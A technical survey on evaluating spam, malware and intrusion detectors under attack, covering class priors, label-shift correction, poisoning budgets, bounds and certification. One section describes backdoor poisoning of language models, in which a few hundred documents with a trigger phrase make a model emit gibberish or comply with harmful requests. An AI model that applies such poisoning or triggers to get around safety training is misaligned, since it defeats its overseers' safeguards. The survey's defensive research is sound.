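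The detection rate and the false positive rate do not depend on the class prior. The ROC curve, which plots one against the other at every threshold, and the area under it do not depend on the prior either. *Confidently Wrong*, a 2026 study of detectors for malicious instructions in text given to language models, explains that each rate at a fixed threshold is computed from samples of only one class, so the mix of classes cannot affect it. Calibration error pooled over both classes does change with the mix.

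In their 2014 spam experiment, Biggio and colleagues assumed that the spammer could not change the test prior, although real spammers can send more mail. This assumption did not affect the filters' scores, because the scores were the area under the part of the ROC curve with at most 10% false positives, which does not depend on the prior.

A detector with a good ROC curve can still be of little use at a realistic prior. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on tools for detecting when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When 2% of the agent's runs were attacks, its precision at the chosen threshold was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, its calculated precision was 0.004.

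The kind of legitimate data mattered about as much as the prior. At the same 2% attack rate, precision was 0.117 when all the negatives were ordinary benign runs and 0.039 when all of them were "hard" negatives, which the detector flagged more often. An attacker who can generate harmless events that look suspicious can lower precision without changing the prior. An earlier version of the study discarded attack samples until 2% were left, and its confidence interval for that detector was 2.46 times as wide as when the researchers kept all the attacks and gave them less weight.

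The prior can also change which of two detectors an evaluator should prefer. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images, AIDE-ProGAN, with a combination of several detectors. If 1% of images are synthetic, the single detector has a precision of 0.565 and the combination 0.128, because the combination's false positive rate is 9.4 times as high. The combination had looked better before the researchers accounted for how rare synthetic images might be.

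Precision can fall because the prior changed, because the detector got worse, or for both reasons. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion detectors that analyse records of system activity, separates the two causes by dividing precision by the prior. The result, called lift, is how many times more precise the detector's alarms are than alarms raised at random. For a detector named MAGIC, precision fell 1,600-fold from one evaluation target to another. A lower prior accounted for a factor of 280, and a fall in lift from 26 to 4.6 accounted for the remaining factor of 5.7. If error rates stay fixed, a lower prior can only raise the lift of a detector that beats chance, so the change of prior can't explain the fall in lift.

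### Class ratios in malware tests

Malware researchers often collect about as many malicious files as legitimate ones, which can make a detector look better than it is. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared five Android malware detectors on data sets that each contained 19,645 malicious apps but different numbers of legitimate ones. They scored the detectors with a time-averaged version of F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate.

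| Detector | Malware 42% of data | Malware 10% of data |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| MalScan | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| RAMDA | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| HCC | 0.60 | 0.46 |

All five scores fell, and the gap between the best and worst detector grew from 0.06 to 0.19. On the nearly balanced data, an evaluator would have had little reason to avoid RAMDA. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the test prior, because the researchers changed the ratio in the whole data set, from which both training and test apps came. The larger set also contained over six times as many legitimate apps, so the detectors had to handle more variety.

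The 10% figure is uncertain. It comes from a 2019 estimate by the developers of TESSERACT, a framework for testing malware detectors over time. Chow and colleagues found that the share of malware in AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps, varied from month to month. They kept 10% for lack of a better source, and think establishing the true ratio would require help from industry. Other data sets are much further from any plausible ratio. In MalNet, for example, only about 6% of the apps are legitimate.

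Some evaluations still use balanced test data. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026), for example, reports the accuracy and precision of malware classifiers on such data. Those precision figures apply to a user who receives as much malware as legitimate software. An evaluator can still use the detection and false positive rates from such a test by putting them into the precision formula with a more realistic prior.

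That conversion needs an accurate false positive rate, which takes many legitimate samples to measure. According to *EMBER2024* (2025), a benchmark for malware classifiers, many malware detection tasks require false positive rates below 0.1%. At 0.1%, a test with 1,000 legitimate files will produce one false positive on average, and often none. An evaluator who got none and entered a rate of zero would calculate a precision of 100% at every prior.

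### Evaluating over a range of attack rates

Nobody knows next year's attack rate, and the attacker has some control over it. In *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) therefore replaced a single prior with a range. For each threshold, they took the detection and false positive rates from the ROC curve and calculated precision at several priors, from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. They then plotted detection rate against precision, with one curve for each prior. The user can read off the precision at the highest and lowest attack rates considered plausible.

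*Evaluation of Classifiers* (Cárdenas and Baras, 2006) has the same kind of graph with the share of alarms that are false on the horizontal axis, for priors from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. More recently, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of priors. In its example, even a defence that leaves 99.9% of legitimate interactions alone has a precision of only 47.4% when one interaction in a thousand is an attack. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks should make up a larger share of the cases.

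Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon then let an intruder choose any attack rate between $\hat p-\delta_l$ and $\hat p+\delta_u$, where $\hat p$ is the estimated rate. The evaluator also sets allowances for new false alarms and for attacks that evade detection, then looks for the threshold with the best worst-case result over all these choices. The worst attack rate for expected cost is usually the top of the range, since misses tend to cost more than false alarms, while the worst for precision is the bottom. An evaluator who tests only high attack rates will therefore miss the case in which the intruder attacks rarely and the staff stop trusting the alarms.

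When the intruder can choose any rate from 0 to 1, the three researchers call this a "chosen-intrusion rate attack". Cárdenas and Baras work through an example with a poor detector, which catches 75% of intrusions and raises false alarms on 50% of normal events. The attacker cannot alter any features and controls only the attack rate $p$. An operator who investigates exactly when there is an alarm makes the wrong decision with probability $0.5(1-p)+0.25p$, which reaches 0.5 when there are no attacks. An operator who never investigates is wrong with probability $p$, which can reach 1. The operator does best by choosing at random, following the alarms with probability 4/5 and ignoring them with probability 1/5:

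$$\tfrac45\,(0.5-0.25p)+\tfrac15\,p=0.4$$

The terms in $p$ cancel, so the error rate is 40% whatever value of $p$ the attacker chooses. This is because the randomised rule makes false alarms and missed intrusions equally likely, at 40% each.

That guarantee can leave the operator worse off. If 1% of events are attacks, an operator who ignores every alarm is wrong 1% of the time, while the "secure" strategy is wrong 40% of the time. The example treats a missed intrusion as no worse than a false alarm. Few organisations would accept that, but giving misses more weight would not remove the general problem. An operator who allows for every attack rate from 0 to 1 prepares for rates that a real attacker may have no means or reason to choose. The example also assumes that the attacker wants to maximise the operator's errors, but Cárdenas and Baras point out that some attackers would rather minimise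 their chance of detection.

Cárdenas and colleagues tried a narrower range on a simple detector that raised an alarm whenever a program ran with an unusually long input. They tuned it on two weeks of logs with 81,108 program executions, 13 of them attacks, setting the cost of a missed attack at 850 and of a false alarm at 100. The best threshold had an expected cost of 0.028 per execution, but its cost rose to 0.069 on three other weeks of logs, which represented later operation. They then chose a higher threshold to allow for 10% of attacks evading detection, a few more false alarms, and a slightly lower attack rate. This threshold had a worst-case cost of 0.052 and an actual cost of 0.027 in the other three weeks.

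There were only thirteen attacks, and the researchers picked the allowances themselves, so this illustrates the method more than it tests it. Attacks were less than half as frequent in the operating period, which can't explain a rise in cost. The rise came from programs that normally ran with long inputs and from attacks that resembled normal use, so an evaluator who varied only the prior would not have predicted it.

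### Correcting for a shifted prior

If only the prior changes, the defender can estimate the new one without labelling any test data. The assumption that $p(\mathbf{x}|y)$ stays fixed while $p(y)$ changes is called label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use it as follows:

1. Train a classifier on half of the labelled data.
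2. Measure on the other half how often it assigns each class to samples of each true class.
3. Run it on the unlabelled test data and record the share it assigns to each class.
4. Find the class proportions that would produce those shares.
5. Retrain, weighting each sample by the new prior of its class divided by the old one.

With two classes, step 4 is a single equation. If $f$ is the share of test samples that the classifier flags, then:

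$$\hat\pi=\frac{f-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false positive rate}}$$

If the detector with a 95% detection rate and 1% false positives flags 10.4% of the samples, the estimated share of positives is $(0.104-0.01)/0.94$, or 10%. The method works with inaccurate classifiers, as long as the two rates differ and the training data include every class that occurs in the test data.

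Reweighting the classes can also undo the simple training attack described earlier. If spam makes up 66.7% of the poisoned training set but 50% of incoming mail, spam gets a weight of 0.75 and legitimate email a weight of 1.5. The prior odds and the threshold on the likelihood ratio then both return to 1. When the future prior is unknown, Lipton and colleagues advise training on balanced classes and correcting afterwards. A balanced training set can therefore be sensible, even though a balanced test set gives misleading precision.

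### How an attacker defeats the correction

The correction goes wrong when the attacker changes the features within a class, as an evading spammer does. Suppose a filter has the same error rates as the detector above and a training prior of 10%. A spammer triples the spam share to 30% and disguises the messages so well that the filter catches only 20% of them. The filter flags $0.3\times0.2+0.7\times0.01$, or 6.7% of all mail, and the formula gives a spam prior of 6.1%, so the defender concludes that spam has declined. The correction then makes the filter more lenient by raising the threshold on the likelihood ratio from 9 to about 15, although a prior of 30% would call for lowering it to 2.3. An attacker can also inflate the estimate by sending harmless emails that look like spam, which makes the filter block more legitimate mail.

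Collecting more unlabelled email doesn't solve the problem. If disguised spam has the same features as legitimate email, the incoming mail looks exactly as it would if there were less spam. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that correction is impossible without some assumption about what stays the same. They propose reweighting the training data by the estimated priors and checking whether its features then match those of the test data. This can expose disguises that create unfamiliar combinations of words, but not ones that closely copy legitimate mail.

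*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) shows how badly a correction can go wrong even without an attacker. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, centred on $+\mu$ in the positive class and $-\mu$ in the negative class. With equal priors, the best threshold is 0. If the positive class grows to a share $\pi$, the mean of all the data moves to $\mu(2\pi-1)$, but shifting every sample equally can move the mean by the same amount. With $\mu=1$, a standard deviation of 1 and $\pi=0.75$, the mean is 0.5 in both cases, but the best threshold is $-0.55$ after the change of prior and $+0.5$ after the uniform shift. A defender who knows only the mean can't tell which way to move the threshold. The full distributions differ in this example, but an attacker who controls the features of one class can try to make them match.

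Newer estimators mostly keep the assumption that the distribution of features within each class stays fixed. Zhang and Batista (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, update the estimated prior one sample at a time and report better estimates than earlier methods on two image collections. They mention fraud detection as an application because patterns of fraud change, but those changes occur within the fraudulent class, and their method assumes that such changes don't happen. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) tracks a changing prior under the same assumption. The assumption is particularly doubtful for malware, because *ADAPT* (2025) identifies malware's evolving behaviour as the main cause of drift in malware detection.

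The attacker can also exploit timing. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that correction methods typically need a batch of test data and do not handle a continuously changing prior. A filter that estimates its prior from the past week's mail will react late to a one-day flood and stay too strict after it ends. With a shorter window, the filter reacts faster, but its estimate is noisier and the attacker can supply a larger share of the data.

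Correction also gives the attacker new influence over the classifier. When the defender adjusts a filter using incoming mail, that mail partly serves as training data, so someone who can only send email is no longer limited to an exploratory attack. The closest recent experiments concern test-time adaptation, a broader family of methods in which a classifier adjusts to the unlabelled data it receives. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports that an attacker who supplied half of each batch of images succeeded in 90% to 96% of attempts, depending on the adaptation method. When the attacker supplied only 20%, the success rate fell but was still about 3.6 times that of one earlier attack and 12.5 times that of another. The full attack distorted the distribution of labels much less than a version designed only to cause misclassification, so a defender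 who watches for sudden changes in class shares could miss it.

These experiments used images, and the attacker altered features as well as influencing the adaptation, so they do not show how much damage a change of prior alone would do. For the spam filter, an evaluator can find out by running the corrected filter against a flood of ordinary spam and then against an equally large flood of disguised spam. The correction should help in the first test. If it makes the filter more lenient in the second, the organisation needs a prior estimate that does not depend on the filter's decisions, such as one from a random sample of incoming mail that staff label by hand.

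## How many samples of each class can the attacker control?

A capability specification gives, for each class $y$, the fraction of samples that the attacker has inserted or modified, written $p(A{=}\mathrm{T}|Y{=}y)$. The class priors don't determine this fraction, only how many samples of each class a data set contains.

For test data, the evaluator can measure the detection rates for manipulated and unmanipulated samples once, then calculate the overall rate for any value of this fraction. Suppose a filter catches 95% of ordinary spam and 20% of disguised spam, and 30% of all spam comes from spammers who disguise it. Then $p_{\rm ts}(A{=}\mathrm{T}|\mathrm{M})=0.3$, and the filter catches $0.3\times0.2+0.7\times0.95$, or 72.5%, of all spam. For training data, as with the priors, the evaluator has to retrain the classifier for each value.

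### One attack, several percentages

The 101 emails that Nelson and colleagues added to 10,000 give three different percentages.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination rate (share of all training data) | 101 / 10,101 | 1.0% |
| Share of the spam class, $p_{\rm tr}(A{=}\mathrm{T}\mid\mathrm{M})$ | 101 / 5,101 | 2.0% |
| Share of the legitimate class, $p_{\rm tr}(A{=}\mathrm{T}\mid\mathrm{L})$ | 0 / 5,000 | 0% |

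The contamination rate is the average of the two class shares, weighted by the priors. Here it is $0.505\times0.0198+0.495\times0$, or 0.01. A contamination rate of 1% therefore doesn't determine the class shares, which can be very different when one class is rare. If only 500 of the 10,000 emails were spam, the attacker's 101 emails would still be 1.0% of the training data, but 17% of the spam class.

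The denominator can also cause confusion. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of poisoned samples by the size of the training set after the attack, and the figures for SpamBayes follow the same rule. Dividing by the number of clean samples instead makes little difference at 1%, but an attacker who doubles the training set has contaminated it by 50% under the first definition and 100% under the second.

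The result also depends on what counts as a sample. Nelson and colleagues point out that 204 attack emails, 2% of the total, contained 6.4 to 7 times as many words as the original 10,000 emails. The attacker had therefore written about 87% of the text. SpamBayes counts how many emails contain a word, so the email is the right unit for this filter, but a defender who monitored the volume of text would notice the attack at once.

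### Insertion, replacement and relabelling

When an attacker inserts, replaces or relabels samples, the share of samples in each class depends on whether "class" means an email's true class or the class the organisation recorded for it. The table again starts from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the attacker can affect 1,000.

| What the attacker does | True spam | True legitimate | Recorded spam | Recorded legitimate |
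|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts spam that the organisation records as spam | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Inserts spam that the organisation records as legitimate | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Relabels legitimate emails as spam | 0% | 20% | 16.7% | 0% |

Evaluators could correctly describe the relabelling attack as control of 20% of the legitimate class or 17% of the spam class, depending on whether they count samples by true class or recorded class. The true class is the natural choice for describing access, since a spammer writes spam and other people write legitimate mail, but the learning algorithm uses the recorded class. The 2014 framework has only one variable, $Y$, for both.

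An evaluator can remove the ambiguity by writing $\tilde Y$ for the recorded label and specifying $p(\tilde Y|Y,A{=}\mathrm{T})$, the probability that an attack sample of a given true class gets a given label. The attacker chooses this probability if they control the labels; otherwise it depends on how the organisation labels its data.

Biggio and colleagues ran into this problem in an experiment on network intrusion. Their detector learned what normal web traffic looks like and flagged anything unusual, so it had no labelled malicious samples and treated all its training data as normal. The simulated attacker added malicious packets to those data. The researchers assigned these packets to class M because they were in fact malicious. Every malicious training packet was an attack sample, so $p_{\rm tr}(A{=}\mathrm{T}|\mathrm{M})$ was 1 however few there were, and only the prior $p_{\rm tr}(\mathrm{M})$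 reflected the amount of poisoning. If the packets are instead counted as normal, as they were recorded in training, the attacker's share of the normal class grows as more are added, which describes what the detector faced more informatively.

The researchers trained the detector on 20,000 legitimate packets and tested it on another 20,000 legitimate packets and 205 malicious ones. The attack packets had the same byte frequencies as the malicious test packets, which a real attacker could achieve by shuffling the bytes of an intrusion so that it no longer did any harm. They compared two values of $\gamma$, a setting that controls how closely the detector fits individual training samples. Without an attack, the detector with $\gamma=0.5$ performed slightly better than the one with $\gamma=0.01$. At a contamination rate of about 1%, it had become worse, while the performance of the detector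 with $\gamma=0.01$ hardly changed until the rate passed 30%.

One per cent is about 200 packets here, roughly one for each of the 205 intrusions in the test. With $\gamma=0.5$ the detector tends to form a separate peak around each training sample, so a single copy of an intrusion may be enough to make that intrusion look normal. The 1% figure may therefore depend more on the number of intrusions the attacker wanted to hide than on the size of the training set.

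Whether an attacker needs to control labels depends on the attacker's goal. Barreno and colleagues say that in some settings it is safe to assume the attacker can't choose labels, for example when people carefully label the training data by hand. Careful labeling does not stop the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, because the attack emails are spam and a careful person will label them as spam. An attacker who wants to block legitimate mail would gain only a little from having emails labeled as legitimate, but such labels would make it easier for an attacker to get spam through.

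The organisation's training policy also affects how many of the attacker's emails are used for training. If the organisation retrains on all incoming mail, every attack email enters the training set. If it retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker has to write emails that the current filter misclassifies, which Nelson and colleagues think may be possible. The specification should give the number of samples that enter the training set, and use the number sent only to work that out.

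### The contamination that no learner can overcome

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li investigated how much corruption any learning algorithm could withstand. They used the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, in which a learner must, with high probability, produce a classifier whose error rate is below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$, whatever the distribution of the data. Each training example the learner draws is genuine with probability $1-\beta$ and chosen freely by the attacker with probability $\beta$. The attacker knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learner, and has unlimited computing power.

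Kearns and Li gave the learner separate sources of positive and negative examples, and both sources were corrupt at the same rate. In the terms used above, the attacker controls a share $\beta$ of each recorded class. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ once

$$\beta\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For an error limit of 10%, this is $0.1/1.1$, or about 9.1%.

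A simplified example with a single source of emails shows where the formula comes from. An organisation has 1,000 genuine emails, of which 100 are copies of the same newsletter. Nothing in the other 900 indicates whether the newsletter is spam or legitimate. The attacker adds 100 more copies of the newsletter with the wrong label. Whichever label is correct, the training set now contains 100 copies labelled as spam and 100 labelled as legitimate, so the learner cannot determine the correct one. Either label it chooses will be wrong in one of the two cases, and the newsletter is 10% of genuine mail. The attacker has supplied 100 of the 1,100 emails, or 9.1%.

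The disputed kind of email makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the genuine mail, and therefore $\varepsilon(1-\beta)$ of the training set. The attacker has to match that amount, so $\beta=\varepsilon(1-\beta)$, which gives $\beta=\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

Collecting more data does not help, because the number of samples the attacker controls grows with it. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* also shows that when the contamination rate is below the limit by a small gap $\Delta$, the learner needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2+d/\Delta$ examples, where $d$ measures how flexible the class of possible rules is. The first term quadruples when the gap is halved.

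This bound limits how well even the best possible learner can do. Evaluators can easily misuse it by treating it as a prediction of a particular classifier's error. At 1% contamination, the attacker can force an error of $\beta/(1-\beta)$, about 1.01%, on any learner, but a badly designed one may have a much higher error.

The argument also holds only if the attacker can add the newsletter under either label. If attack emails always enter training as spam, the learner can be designed to rely on any copy labeled legitimate, which removes the tie. And as Barreno and colleagues note, not every learning system fits the PAC model.

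In the same paper, Kearns and Li also found that learning from one class alone sharply limits the error rate a learner can tolerate, and that for some families of rules, using both classes provably raises that limit. This matters for detectors that train only on normal traffic.

### Choosing which samples to corrupt

In the newsletter example, all the genuine emails stay in the training set. An attacker who can overwrite samples of their choice can also remove genuine emails. Suppose 200 of 1,000 emails are copies of the newsletter. If the attacker relabels 100 of them, the labels are again evenly split, but the attacker now controls 10% of the data and causes an error of 20%. An attacker who could only insert emails would need 200 for the same effect.

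*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee against each kind of attacker, and shows that a randomised classifier can do better than a fixed one. In the newsletter example, a filter that labels each copy by a coin toss is wrong on half of them in either case, so its error is 5% instead of 10%. The table applies the paper's formulas to an attacker who controls a share $\eta$ of 10%. With finite data, a learner can only approach these values.

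| What the attacker controls | Fixed classifier | Randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of the samples, with any content | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ = 11.1% | $\tfrac12\,\eta/(1-\eta)$ = 5.6% |
| A tenth of their own choice, with any content | $2\eta$ = 20% | $\tfrac32\,\eta$ = 15% |
| The labels of a tenth of their own choice | $2\eta$ = 20% | $\eta$ = 10% |

The first row matches Kearns and Li's attacker and is close to insertion, because the attacker can't choose which genuine samples to remove. Controlling only the labels is as damaging as controlling entire samples when the classifier is fixed, but less damaging when it is randomised.

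The 15% in the second row falls to 10% if the learner has access to the distribution of clean emails, which can be estimated from a large enough sample of clean, unlabelled email. An organisation could therefore benefit from keeping an email archive that outsiders cannot alter, even if nobody has labelled it.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise? (2025)* connects the first two rows of the table. According to Blanc's summary, it shows how to turn a learner with error $\tau$ against the first attacker into one with error of about $\tau(1-\eta)+\eta$ against the second. With $\tau=5.6\%$ and $\eta=10\%$, that gives the 15% in the table. Blanc proves that no general conversion can do better.

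Few organisations would want a randomised spam filter. Blanc shows that a fixed classifier can reach a similar error unless one exact sample, like the newsletter, makes up a noticeable part of the data. He also proves that no single algorithm achieves the best guarantee in both the first row and the third. An organisation that wants the best guarantee therefore has to know whether its attacker inserts samples or changes labels, and it can't determine this from the contamination rate alone.

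### The attacks on SpamBayes

The theoretical limit at 1% contamination is an error of about 1%, but SpamBayes did much worse. Nelson and colleagues took their emails from the TREC 2005 corpus, which contains 52,790 spam and 39,399 legitimate messages.

In this filter, adding one word to an attack email does not affect the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. An attacker who wants to block as much mail as possible should therefore include every word that the mail might contain. The researchers simulated an "optimal" attack with all possible words, which nobody could send, and two practical versions. One used the 98,568 words of the Aspell dictionary, and the other used the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts.

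In the experiment with 10,000 training emails, 1% contamination by the Usenet attack caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues later reported fuller results for inboxes of about 1,000 emails, half of them spam, where 1% contamination meant the attacker had contributed only about ten emails.

| Attack at 1% contamination | Legitimate mail classified correctly | Marked unsure | Marked as spam | Spam caught |
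|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| All possible words | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The Usenet list did more harm than the longer dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. In all three attacks the filter caught more spam than before, since nearly every word now counted as evidence of spam. An evaluator who measured only the detection rate would conclude that poisoning had improved the filter.

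A second, "focused" attack blocks one particular email, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker guesses some of its words and sends spam containing them. Barreno and colleagues tried this on 35 target emails, again at 1% contamination. The filter classified 78% of the targets correctly when the attacker guessed 10% of the words, 30% when the attacker guessed 30%, and 5.8% when the attacker guessed half. Partial guesses work because the scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

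The same researchers tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It trains small filters with and without each candidate email, and rejects the email if including it makes the filters noticeably less accurate on a set of known messages. RONI rejected every dictionary attack email and brought the share of legitimate mail classified correctly back to 95%. It also rejected about 3% of harmless training emails and made training roughly a hundred times slower.

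RONI was much weaker against the focused attack, removing 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed 10% of the words and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. A focused attack email hardly changes how the known messages are classified, so RONI has little effect to measure. An evaluator of a filter that uses RONI could reasonably assume that no dictionary attack emails reach training, but would have to assume that most focused attack emails do.

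### A share or a count?

All the limits so far are shares of the data. But an attacker has a certain number of accounts, web pages or compromised machines, and that number doesn't grow when the victim collects more data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a backdoor's success in a language model depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training data.

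The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, though some of the smaller ones got half or double that. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

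The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter models and 0.00016% for the largest models, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Among models of the same size, the amount of clean text also made little difference.

Two further experiments supported the result. In one, the researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned two older chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and the number of poisoned samples again mattered more than their share of the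 data.

The attack's success also depended on when the poisoned samples appeared in training. The attack needed more samples when many of them fell into the same training step, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The specification for a filter that retrains every week should therefore include both the number of attack samples and when they arrive.

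### Does a constant count apply to security classifiers?

SpamBayes shows why the answer depends on the attack. Suppose a word appears in every attack email, in a fraction $h$ of legitimate emails, and in no genuine spam. The fraction of training spam containing the word equals the attacker's share of the spam class, $a=p_{\rm tr}(A{=}\mathrm{T}|\mathrm{M})$, and the word's raw spam score is $a/(a+h)$. In the table, the attack stays at 101 emails while the clean training set grows, and half of the clean set is always spam.

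| Clean training emails | Attacker's share of the spam class | Score of a word found in 1% of legitimate mail | Score of a word found in no clean email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 0.66 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.17 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.02 | 1 |

For the common word, clean emails dilute the attack, so the attacker needs a constant share of the training emails. Nothing dilutes the attack on the new word, so the attacker needs a constant number of emails. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value, but the strength of the pull depends on how many training emails contain the word, which is 101 in every row, so the pull stays the same.

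A backdoor trigger that never occurs in clean data is like the new word. This probably explains part of what Souly and colleagues found, although they also suggest that larger models learn more from each example. The dictionary attack is like the common word, because the attacker tries to reverse what the filter has learned from ordinary mail. The attacker in the newsletter example also has to match the genuine copies one for one.

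A targeted attack on one sample falls in between. Its success probably depends on how many clean samples closely resemble the target and how sensitive the algorithm is to individual samples. For instance, Alparslan's single mislabelled copy reversed almost every prediction of a random forest but very few of a logistic regression's.

There is less direct evidence for security classifiers. The backdoor of Nassiri and colleagues worked with ten poisoned rows, but each run used only 2,000 rows, so the result does not show whether ten would suffice among 200,000. An evaluator can test this by fixing the number of attack samples and training on increasingly large clean sets. The specification should limit the number of samples if the attack keeps working, and their share of the class if it weakens. Reporting both, along with the size of the training set, lets readers convert between them.

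An attack can look more or less feasible depending on whether the attacker's limit is stated as a number of samples or as a percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier work on language models assumed the attacker controls a percentage, such as 0.1%. For their largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length they used, but 250 documents were enough for their attack to succeed.

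A 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues concluded that attackers can feasibly get documents into training data by modifying the public web. The feasibility of doing this with fine-tuning data, which often come from outside contractors, appears to be less well studied. This research doesn't provide a number for a private spam filter, so the evaluator has to work out how many emails one sender can get past rate limits and into the training set before the next retraining.

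### Calculating how much poisoning a classifier withstands

Simulating an attack tests a classifier against that attack only, whereas certification methods prove that no attack within a given budget can succeed. The budget is usually a number of samples.

One way to get such a guarantee is to split the training data among many classifiers and let them vote. Suppose an organisation divides its emails among 101 filters, assigning each email independently of the others. A poisoned email can then affect only one filter. If 80 filters classify a new message as spam and 21 as legitimate, the attacker must change 30 votes to reverse the decision, so 29 poisoned emails cannot do it, whatever they contain. The guarantee applies only to that message, and each filter learns from about 1% of the data, which may make it less accurate.

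*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who can change only training labels and want one test sample to get a particular label. It defines robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test sample the attacker's chosen label. It proves that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no efficient method that works in all cases is known or likely to exist.

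They therefore calculate a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the training data into small parts, compute the exact minimum number of changes for each part, and add the results. The sum never exceeds the true minimum, because a classifier that fits the whole changed data set also fits each part. For the upper bound, they search for a classifier that gives the target the label the attacker wants and requires few changes to the training data.

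In tests of the method on 15 public data sets, changing 3% of the labels was enough on average in the most fragile case. In a collection of thousands of handwritten digits, changing two labels from "0" to "4" made it possible to classify one particular "0" as a "4".

The definition requires only that an error on the target be possible, and does not consider which classifier the organisation's algorithm would choose. Several linear classifiers may fit the changed labels, and the algorithm may pick one that still gets the target right. Many algorithms also accept a few training errors, and one of these could get the target wrong after fewer changes than the calculated minimum. The minimum measures how fragile the data set is, so an evaluator should still retrain the real classifier on the changed labels.

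Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, include the training algorithm in the calculation. They write the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Each training sample $i$ has a variable $s_i$, which is 1 if the attacker changes the sample and 0 otherwise, and the budget is the constraint

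$$\sum_i s_i\le n.$$

The attacker may be able to change features by a limited amount, flip labels, or replace samples entirely, and each option has its own constraints. Solving the problem completely gives the worst possible attack within the budget and a proof that no other is worse. Earlier methods for ordinary training procedures calculated only an upper limit on the damage, which could be too high to be useful.

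Finding the exact answer takes a lot of computation, and Sosnin and colleagues did it only for small, linear models. The answer also holds only for one initial setting of the model's parameters and one order of the training samples. Their attacker can replace samples but not add them, so a certificate for $n=10$ does not cover a spammer who sends ten extra emails.

The formulation adapts easily to an attacker whose control differs by class. Because every sample has its own variable, an evaluator could replace the single budget with one limit for samples recorded as spam and another for those recorded as legitimate. For an attacker whose emails always enter training as spam, the limit for legitimate samples would be zero.

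## Which features can the attacker change, and how are they linked?

After deciding how many samples the attacker controls, the evaluator also has to specify what those samples can contain. Biggio and colleagues point out that the attacker can't change correlated features independently and has to preserve a sample's malicious function. A feature constraint expresses one such limit as a condition that every altered sample must satisfy.

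### Six kinds of constraint

A detector might examine network flows, where a flow is the series of packets that two machines exchange over one connection. A flow's features might include the port, the number of packets, the total payload (the bytes of content) and the mean payload per packet. In the table, $\mathbf{x}$ is the feature vector of the attacker's original flow, $\mathbf{x}'$ is the altered one, and $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$.

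| Constraint | Condition on $\mathbf{x}'$ | Example for a network flow |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | $x'_j=x_j$ | The port has to be that of the service under attack |
| One-way change | $x'_j\ge x_j$ | Padding can increase the total payload, but nothing can reduce it |
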